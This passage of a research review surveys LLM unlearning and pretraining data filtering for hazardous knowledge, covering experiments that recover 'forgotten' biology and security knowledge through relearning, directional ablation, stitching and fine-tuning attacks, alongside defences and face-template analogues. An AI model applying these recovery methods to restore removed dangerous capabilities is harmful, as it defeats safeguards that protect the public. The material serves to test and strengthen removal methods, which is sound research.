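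1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) / (length of the longer sentence).

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the facts about the same authors and 0.45 for the similarly phrased questions. The similarly phrased questions restored more names for all three unlearning methods. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the facts restored no names, while the similarly phrased questions restored some within a few training steps.

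Yoon and colleagues infer that unlearning had partly taught the model to avoid questions phrased in a particular way. They therefore rephrased the text to be forgotten in many different ways before unlearning it. The model then forgot faster, lost less of its other knowledge and relearned less when trained on harmless text. In this test too, the model had only recently been taught the facts it was made to forget, so the defence may work less well on knowledge from the main training.

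### Where the knowledge remains

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) examine what unlearning changes inside a model, using a method they call activation stitching. They give the same question to the original model and the unlearned one, then replace the unlearned model's activations at one layer with the original's. The unlearned model's remaining layers finish the computation. If those layers still produce the right answer, unlearning did not destroy their ability to use the original representation.

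They tested three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scores 65.0%. RMU and ELM had changed only a few layers, while SimNPO, a relative of NPO, had changed the whole model.

| Method | Unlearned model | With the original's activations | Agrees with the original's version of the question | Agrees with its own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.6% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 11.8% |
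| ELM | 24.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 12.0% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 65.4% | 64.0% | 11.0% |

All three models recovered almost completely, but this does not prove that they still had the knowledge. In the test reported in the last two columns, the original model saw the options in a different order, so the right answer had a different letter. The stitched model usually chose the letter that was right in the original model's version of the question. The original model had therefore supplied the answer, and the unlearned layers had only passed it on. Stitching is also not a practical threat, because anyone who can do it already has the original model.

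Sharma and Trivedi then tested whether knowledge could be recovered without the original model. They computed a single direction from the unlearned model alone and removed it from that model's activations. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9% for RMU and from 24.1% to 39.4% for ELM, with no loss of general knowledge. Changes of the same size in random directions had no effect. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports a similar result and proposes that RMU works in two ways: it floods the activations with junk, which a tester can remove, and it makes some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is gone. INLP and R-LACE also delete directions, but they do so to hide information in an embedding rather than to recover it.

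The choice of probe mattered as much as it does for embeddings. A linear probe that predicted the letter of the correct answer from the RMU model's activations was right 33% of the time, which fits the earlier finding that probes do little better than chance. A probe that judged each option separately was right 48% of the time on the same model.

### A defence that changes the minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most and ranks them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Xiao and colleagues measured the activations before unlearning (h₀), after unlearning (hᵤ) and after relearning (hᵣ). For a component in the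 direction v, the share of the change that relearning reversed is

(hᵤ − hᵣ)·v / (hᵤ − h₀)·v.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change in the minor components. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and three other methods.

Xiao and colleagues derive this pattern from a simplified model of training, which assumes that the weights change only slightly. If a component has variance s² and relearning lasts n steps, the share reversed is about

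1 − exp(−k s² n),

where k is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant component, it has reversed only 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance. They add that minor components mostly encode details of individual texts, so training on other texts gives little guidance on how to restore them.

Their defence, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average direction and the few largest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training mainly changes the minor components. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain parts of each layer as different from the originals as possible. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier defence that filters weight updates in a related way, and compared it with SAM, which looks for weights that can be altered slightly with little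 effect on performance.

They tested the defence with Deeb and Roger's method, by training on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The MMLU scores come from the models that unlearned computer security.

| Method | Security, unlearned | Security, after relearning | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | not reported | 64.0% | not reported | 65.1% |
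| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% | 61.3% |
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% | 65.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.7% |

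The best methods of 2026 do far better than those of 2024. RMU, NPO and gradient ascent lost most of their effect on security after relearning, while the last two combinations kept accuracy within about seven points of chance on both subjects and hardly affected general knowledge.

CIR accounts for more of the improvement than MCU. Without CIR, adding MCU to MLP Breaking lowered the security score after relearning only from 55.8% to 52.0%. The combination with SAM, which Xiao and colleagues left out of their main comparison, does better than MCU on security but worse on biology. These differences are also uncertain because the tests were small. The full sets had 203 security questions and 144 biology questions, so the held-out parts had about 41 and 29. MCU's 3.3-point advantage over CIR alone in biology amounts to about one question.

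Xiao and colleagues found better evidence for the explanation when they removed other directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones. After relearning, the security score was 31.6% with the 32 dominant directions removed, 36.9% with the next 32 removed, and 37.6% with 32 random directions removed. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR also reduced relearning on two other models. After relearning, Gemma2-9B scored only 24.3% on security, but Qwen3-8B still scored 36.4%.

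Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to imitate its activations on some of the forgotten facts. In security, accuracy on the other forgotten facts returned to 58.6% for gradient ascent but only 28.7% for the combination with MCU. They describe this attacker as strictly stronger than ordinary relearning, but against MCU on security it recovered less. The attack minimized the squared distance between activations, which depends mostly on the dominant components, so it gave little weight to the components that the defence relies on. They did not test jailbreaks, or compressing the weights to fewer digits, which can also revive forgotten knowledge.

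A method that works on one model may fail on another. Atil and colleagues tested RMU and two variants, one of them their own, on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They combined forgetting and general knowledge into a score from 0 to 1. On Qwen2.5, RMU scored 0.30, the same as the untreated model, and the better variant reached 0.33. On Mistral, their own variant raised the score from 0.28 to 0.43. On Llama 3.1, that variant scored 0.00, which means general knowledge had fallen to about the level of guessing.

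### Benign questions that unlearned models cannot answer

Unlearning can also remove too much. Li and colleagues reported that CUT preserved performance on college biology and computer science but caused a large drop on introductory virology and computer security. The overall MMLU score barely reflected this loss because it averages over many subjects.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for lost knowledge that standard benchmarks miss. They tested RMU, NPO and two methods based on gradient ascent. They took keywords from the forgotten text and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, if the forgotten text described mixing dangerous chemicals, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The unlearned models got the lowest grade on 75.2% of these questions,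 usually for incomplete or meaningless answers, although the original model could answer them.

They then trained another model to search for unrelated questions that an unlearned model would fail, and 98.7% of the answers got the lowest grade. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that had produced the worst answers, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model fails ordinary questions. A search can find many such failures, but users might rarely run into them. The 75.2% figure is more informative because the researchers wrote those questions without consulting the unlearned model, though those questions cover only topics close to the forgotten text.

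Repairing the damage was difficult. When Ko and colleagues trained the models on questions the models had failed, or added those questions to the text to be kept and repeated the unlearning, some harmful knowledge came back and new gaps appeared. The newer defences may have the same problem, because Xiao and colleagues checked for damage with MMLU and Wikipedia text, the kind of standard tests that missed these gaps.

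Overlap between representations may explain some of the losses. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, studied requests to remove particular people, brands or groups from a model. A model stores more things than it has dimensions, so unrelated ones can share directions, and removing one can damage another. They show that someone could exploit this by requesting the removal of permitted names to damage the model's knowledge of a name outside the request. Their defence identifies the names at risk before the removal and restores the model's knowledge of them afterwards.

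### When making recovery harder is enough

Defenders of unlearning can reply that safety may not require deleting dangerous knowledge. Deeb and Roger themselves accept that making it hard enough to access might be sufficient.

The argument for unlearning is strongest for models that a company keeps on its own servers. Outsiders cannot read the activations, and they can change the weights only through whatever training service the company offers. The company can apply unlearning again after customers use that service. Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for this situation. They suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and letting vetted researchers use the original for work such as virology or security testing. An attacker using the unlearned model would then have to overcome both its training to refuse harmful requests and the unlearning.

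The argument for unlearning is weaker for models that anyone can download. Relearning can help even people who already have dangerous text to train on, since the model in Deeb and Roger's test returned facts that were not in the training text. Benign relearning doesn't require dangerous text at all. The newer defences do seem to make relearning harder, and Xiao and colleagues argue that no amount of training on related text could reliably restore the minor components. But they tested only two kinds of attack, and someone who has the weights can keep trying others.

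How much protection this gives depends on how hard the knowledge is to recover, which nobody can calculate in advance. Encryption also protects information without deleting it, but cryptographers can estimate how much computation an attack would take. For unlearning, the only estimates come from attacks that researchers have tried. RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks, but people then broke it with prompts they wrote by hand. Deeb and Roger prefer to test for removal partly because developers have repeatedly overestimated how well their models resist jailbreaks, and a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have.

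## Dangerous knowledge kept out of the model during training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead remove the relevant text before training, so that the model never learns it. This is expensive to study because each new filter requires training another model from scratch. But unlearning research needs these models for comparison with models that learned the knowledge and then had it removed.

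### A model that never had the knowledge

A relearning test can compare an unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model learns it much faster from the same training, its weights must still contain something useful. The other model is the natural baseline because its weights can't depend on a fact that left no trace in its training text, so it automatically meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal.

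Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that behaviour alone is a poor test of whether knowledge is gone. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, which they call an oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

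A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so the old weights must have caused the difference. The result was the same for models that were meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

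1. A keyword list picks out suspicious documents. A language model compiled the list from the 24,453 documents in the hazardous biology collection that accompanies the WMDP benchmark. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that score above a threshold.

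The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion in a main stage and 50 billion in a last stage that used a more specialised mix of text. The baseline model trained on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter", the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the last. The "weak filter" was the same in the main stage, but the team used the classifier in the last stage and removed only 5.0% of documents there. They used some of the remaining text twice so that the filtered models trained for as long as the baseline.

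A model can answer some WMDP questions correctly without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two subsets. One has 868 questions and excludes those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, for which the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options.

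The filtered models did worse than the baseline on the first subset and scored at chance on the second. Their general knowledge, reading and common sense showed no overall decline. However, the keyword list and the questions both come from the WMDP project, so the filter may work less well on hazardous topics that the benchmark does not cover.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by training each one on the hazardous collection for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. Some of these unfiltered models also had latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its activations.

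The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the others. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better than filtering in one test, which used multiple-choice questions and an attack that altered activations directly.

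The absolute protection is less impressive, since 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting such text may be the harder part and could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

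### What filtering leaves possible

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the team combined it with filtering. The combination also resisted misleading activations and prompts with worked examples better than filtering alone. It failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

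A search tool could supply the missing facts in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may then add little, because a person could use the search tool directly. That argument is weaker if the results are hard to understand or combine.

A model may also infer some of the missing knowledge from permitted science. Maiwald and colleagues provide a rough measure of this with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all proteins labelled as viral from some of the training sets. One test asked the models to rank the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with a 95% interval of 13% to 60%. The filtered models had evidently learned something about viruses from non-viral proteins, some of which are similar to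 viral ones.

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Deep Ignorance filter had 98% recall but only 44% precision. It caught nearly all the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. A filter can miss short passages in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

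Filtering seems to work better for factual knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on text filtered for toxic content was not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

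### How the effect changes with size

Several teams have since trained models of different sizes to see whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Their language models had at most 5 billion weights, so the results add evidence about new methods and subjects, but not about models larger than those in Deep Ignorance.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents preserved more of the models' knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and as well as their largest document-filtered model with about 1/30. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

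Resistance to fine-tuning did not improve as clearly. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage of document filtering over unlearning was therefore much smaller than in Deep Ignorance.

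The protein models gave a similarly mixed result. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models and cost more to undo, but recovery at 3 billion weights still took only $47 to $79 of computing time. The effect was also uneven across viruses, with one family accounting for about 78% of the decline in the 3-billion-weight model's ability to predict viral sequences.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering more durable by training against the removed text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

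| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filter | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filter with gradient ascent during training | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model. That is about the length of a novel, too little text to teach much medicine. The measure probably exaggerates recovery, because only the filtered model was fine-tuned on medical papers, and some of its improvement may reflect their style. Fine-tuning both models, as Deeb and Roger did, would give a fairer comparison.

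The models trained with gradient ascent also show a limit of using the never-trained model as a standard for comparison. They relearned medicine up to 20 times more slowly than the ordinary filtered models, which had themselves seen almost no medical text. A difference in medical knowledge can't explain so large a gap, so gradient ascent must have made the subject harder to learn, and an attacker might find a way around that obstacle. In longer attacks on the two largest models, the advantage of gradient ascent over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared by the end.

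### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Filtering requires developers to check the whole training collection, and it comes too late for a finished model. Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper route based on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, so that the model stops showing the unwanted ability.
2. Create a second model with random weights.
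3. Train the second model to imitate the first on ordinary text.

The second model learns to imitate the first one's behavior but does not inherit its weights, where hidden knowledge may remain. In the tests with Korean and arithmetic, the copies relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned originals, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The quality of the unlearning still mattered. The arithmetic model unlearned with RMU was worse at addition and subtraction, and better at multiplication and division, than the one unlearned with another method, and its copy was less resistant to relearning.

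Training a copy from scratch costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly. If θ is its weights and N is random noise, the copy starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN.

The constant α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, nothing changes, and when both are 1, the weights are entirely random. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on permitted tasks or has gone through the training data once.

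Let P be a model's performance on the unwanted task after relearning. Lee and colleagues measured robustness as

(P for the copy − P for the unlearned model) / (P for the oracle − P for the unlearned model).

A value of 0 means that copying brought no benefit, and 1 means that the copy resisted relearning as well as an oracle, a model that never had the ability. Raising α increased both robustness and the computing power required. At the strongest setting, the method matched an oracle with 60% to 80% of the computing power needed to train one, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

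The results were weaker on WMDP. The team applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights, and shrank its weights by a quarter without adding noise. The copies relearned biology and computer security more slowly, but their MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the copies too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Training the copies for longer remains untested at this size.

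### Confining knowledge to weights that developers can delete

Another approach lets the model learn from dangerous text but controls where it stores the result. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique, which blocks or scales parts of the gradient so that chosen examples update only chosen weights. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treats the training text in three ways:

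- Text labelled as dangerous updates only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

This method can tolerate labelling errors better than filtering. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also tends to update them more strongly. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

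The researchers then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an unfiltered model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. SGTM also slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%.

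In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds four small removable modules to each layer, one each for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could give trusted users the full model and everyone else a version with some modules removed. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five versions they studied would have taken five times as much compute.

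GRAM models behaved much like filtered ones at every size, including after fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens of the removed subject. This fine-tuning attack was small compared with the one in Deep Ignorance. The team also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above.

When half the training text had no labels, GRAM left the model less able to predict text on the removed subject than filtering did. Roland and colleagues measured the remaining skill as the fraction of normal training that would produce it, which was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Even 0.60 represents considerable skill, although some of it comes from general language ability. They warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one that relies on much of the same knowledge.

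### What developers report about released models

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch. At their chosen threshold, filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. This removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, but that model knew little about these subjects. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

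The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. A classifier that followed written instructions performed best on documents written by a language model. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

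OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text from the training data of gpt-oss, which it released with downloadable weights in August 2025, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and to complete computer security exercises.

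In biology, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. It did about as well as o3 on average on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so they may have underestimated what those models could do.

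Unlike a relearning test, this study measures the added danger of a release, not whether the filter removed any knowledge. It compares gpt-oss with what attackers could already obtain, and it allows web searches. Its closest test of the filter is a comparison with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had trained on about twice as much biology text. The two did about equally well on biology tests, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction in biology text had no substantial effect. The comparison is weak evidence because the models also differed in other ways, but the result is plausible, since a model can learn a subject from half of the available text.

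Other developers publish less. O'Brien and colleagues found several developers that mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none that gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who supervised the Deep Ignorance work, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

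## How the cases compare and what a convincing test contains

Developers usually test a removal method against the kind of reader they designed it to stop. The table compares those results with a stronger test of each method. It includes one method not yet discussed, TEMPER, which Öztürk and colleagues compared with ten earlier methods on face templates. TEMPER compresses each template with a linear map trained to keep a classifier uncertain about gender. Percentages in the two test columns are accuracies unless marked. Guessing gives 50% for gender and race and 25% for the security questions.

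| Method and what it should remove | Guarantee | Developers' usual test | Stronger test | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-adversarial networks: gender in photographs | None | Commercial classifier, 81.2% (97.2% before) | Restoring altered photographs recovered much of the hidden information | True match rate 90.3% → 83.5% |
| Adversarial training: race in tweets | None in practice | The adversary, 49.0% | Fresh attackers, 56.0% to 59.7% | Sentiment accuracy 67.4% → 64.7% |
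| PFRNet: gender in face templates | None | Linear classifier, 49.8% to 58.6% | Matching, 79.5% on average | Equal error rate up 0.8 to 2.7 points |
| PE-MIU: gender in face templates | None | Classifiers, 44.7% to 51.9% | Matching, 89.0% on average | Equal error rate up 0.1 to 0.9 points |
| LEACE: chest tubes in X-rays | Linear guardedness on the fitting data | Linear probe, AUROC 0.500 | Nonlinear attacker within diagnosis groups, AUROC 0.771 | AUROC of linear diagnosis 0.907 → 0.731 |
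| TEMPER with 42 numbers: gender in face templates | None | Four families of fresh attackers, at most 51.7% | Attackers trained on people from the test collection, 53.6% | True match rate 97.6% → 81.0% |
| Reconstruction with an HSIC penalty: race in tweets | Only if training reaches independence | Most fresh attackers near chance | 10 to 13 of 20 tests rejected independence | Profession accuracy 80.5% → 74%, on biographies |
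| RMU: computer security | None | Direct questions, 28.7% (57.6% before) | After training on other facts, 54.6% | MMLU 65.1% → 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU: computer security | None | Direct questions, 25.9% (57.6% before) | After training on other facts, 31.6% | MMLU 65.1% → 64.7% |
| Filtering: biological threats | Flagged documents never enter training | Near chance on the stricter questions | Over ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards to fine-tuning | No overall decline |

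### What separates the removals that held

The methods that failed mostly did what their developers had trained or proved them to do. Adversarial training defeated its adversary, and RMU stopped the model from answering direct questions, but the information survived in forms that neither the adversary nor the direct questions picked up. A proof of erasure doesn't help if it leaves out a reader that can still recover the information. On face templates, Öztürk and colleagues found that LEACE cut a linear attacker's accuracy for gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, while a network with four hidden layers still identified gender with 96.0% accuracy, about the same as without erasure.

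The more durable removals mostly discard information or keep the network from acquiring it. When TEMPER reduces a template from 512 numbers to 22, the loss of dimensions alone accounts for more than 80% of the fall in leakage. Obliviator also shrinks embeddings, and filtering withholds the text from the network. The defence that combines CIR and MCU is an exception because it adjusts a finished model, and it is unclear whether it deletes the knowledge or only makes it hard to recover.

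The loss in utility is another clue to whether the information is gone. A removal method that barely reduces a face recogniser's accuracy, such as PE-MIU, deserves suspicion because identity determines gender. But a large loss does little to show that removal worked. RMU lowered general knowledge scores by 12 points and still failed the relearning test. When Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt PFRNet, every version that brought gender prediction below 92% had a true match rate under 0.1%, too low to be useful for recognition.

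### Why a classifier is a poor guide for removal

INLP and adversarial training both use a classifier to locate the unwanted attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier can rely on the wrong features even when the right ones are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the attribute is correlated with the task label among the examples closest to the boundary between the groups.

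Suppose an embedding has one number for gender, g, and one for profession, t. Women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and men are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The rule "g > 0" always identifies gender, and the nearest person is 1 unit from its boundary. The rule "g + t > 0" is also always right, and the nearest person is 1.41 units away. Training that looks for the widest margin therefore chooses the second rule, which mixes in profession. INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), and the profession number becomes

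t − (g + t)/2 = (t − g)/2.

A profession classifier that used only t was fair before the attempt to remove gender, but because of that attempt it now gives a man and a woman in the same profession different scores.

Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect with "clean" classifiers, trained only on examples that shared one value of the unwanted attribute so that they could not learn to use it. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. In one experiment, the classifier had to spot contradictions between sentences, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the task label and the attribute were correlated. Stopping INLP earlier could still leave a classifier that depended on the attribute. On artificial text where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's predicted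 probability moved by about 25 points when the researchers changed the attribute. Adversarial training also made a clean classifier depend on the attribute that the training was meant to remove.

The proof assumes a fixed embedding with neatly separated features, but the experiments do not. The paper appeared before LEACE, which needs no trained classifier but can cause similar damage. In the X-ray data, for example, equalizing the averages lowered the diagnosis scores of patients with a tube.

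Kumar and colleagues also argue that an attribute's presence in a representation is not in itself a failure, since the main classifier may ignore it. They propose a spuriousness score,

|1 − A/A*|,

where A is the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation, and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. A score of zero means that the classifier does as well as a clean one. This suits a company that wants fair decisions from its own classifier. It is no help to a person whose ethnicity a thief can read from a stolen template.

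### From faces to dangerous knowledge

The face evidence is relevant to language models mainly because the training objectives have the same weakness. They reward a change that stops one method from extracting the information, whether or not the information is gone. The gap between an RMU model's accuracy on direct questions and its accuracy after relearning resembles the gap between what a training adversary and a fresh attacker can recover. In both settings, the permitted task is also entangled with the unwanted information. For example, a model that can help develop vaccines needs much of the virology that someone could misuse.

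The cases also differ in how much information an attacker needs. Gender is one label per person, and correctly inferring even one sensitive attribute is a complete privacy violation. Building a weapon requires many linked facts and skills, and knowing only some of them may be harmless. If a plan needs ten independent facts and a model gets each right half the time, it will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. The actual risk can be higher because real facts are less independent and a user can check answers or look up what is missing. The model may also infer some of the missing facts, as the filtered protein models did.

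The cases also differ in what an attacker has access to. Someone who has only a released embedding cannot add information to it, but someone with a model's weights can retrain the model and restore an ability even after it was completely removed. The face results therefore understate the threat to downloadable models. They also make removal look easier to verify than it is, because an ability that appears after retraining may have been left in the model or learned again.

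The strongest reason for optimism about removing information from language models is that specialised hazardous knowledge may share fewer features with general ability than gender shares with identity. There is no theorem that a model must know about biological weapons to write or do arithmetic. The filtered models showed no overall decline on general tests, whereas TEMPER's true match rate fell by 16.6 points. However, hazardous knowledge is far from cleanly separated from harmless knowledge, since unlearned models often failed harmless questions on neighbouring topics.

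The face evidence is therefore more useful for deciding how to test removal than for judging what removal can achieve. An unlearned model that fails direct questions may still contain the information, just as a face template may when it defeats only the adversary it was trained against. But repeated failures with faces don't show that dangerous knowledge is impossible to remove, because part of the difficulty with faces comes from the link between gender and identity.

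### What a probe's accuracy measures

A high probe score can mislead as well as a low one, because a large probe may memorize the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with an artificial task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

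| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but much better at memorizing. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

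This is not a reason to prefer weak attackers in a privacy test, because memorizing helps here only when the same words appear in training and testing. With faces, an attacker could similarly recognise people from its training data and recall their gender. Testing on new people removes that advantage without limiting the attacker's power. For one TEMPER model, Öztürk and colleagues report that a deep attacker correctly classified 88.7% of the images of people in its training data, but its balanced accuracy on new people was 51.7%.

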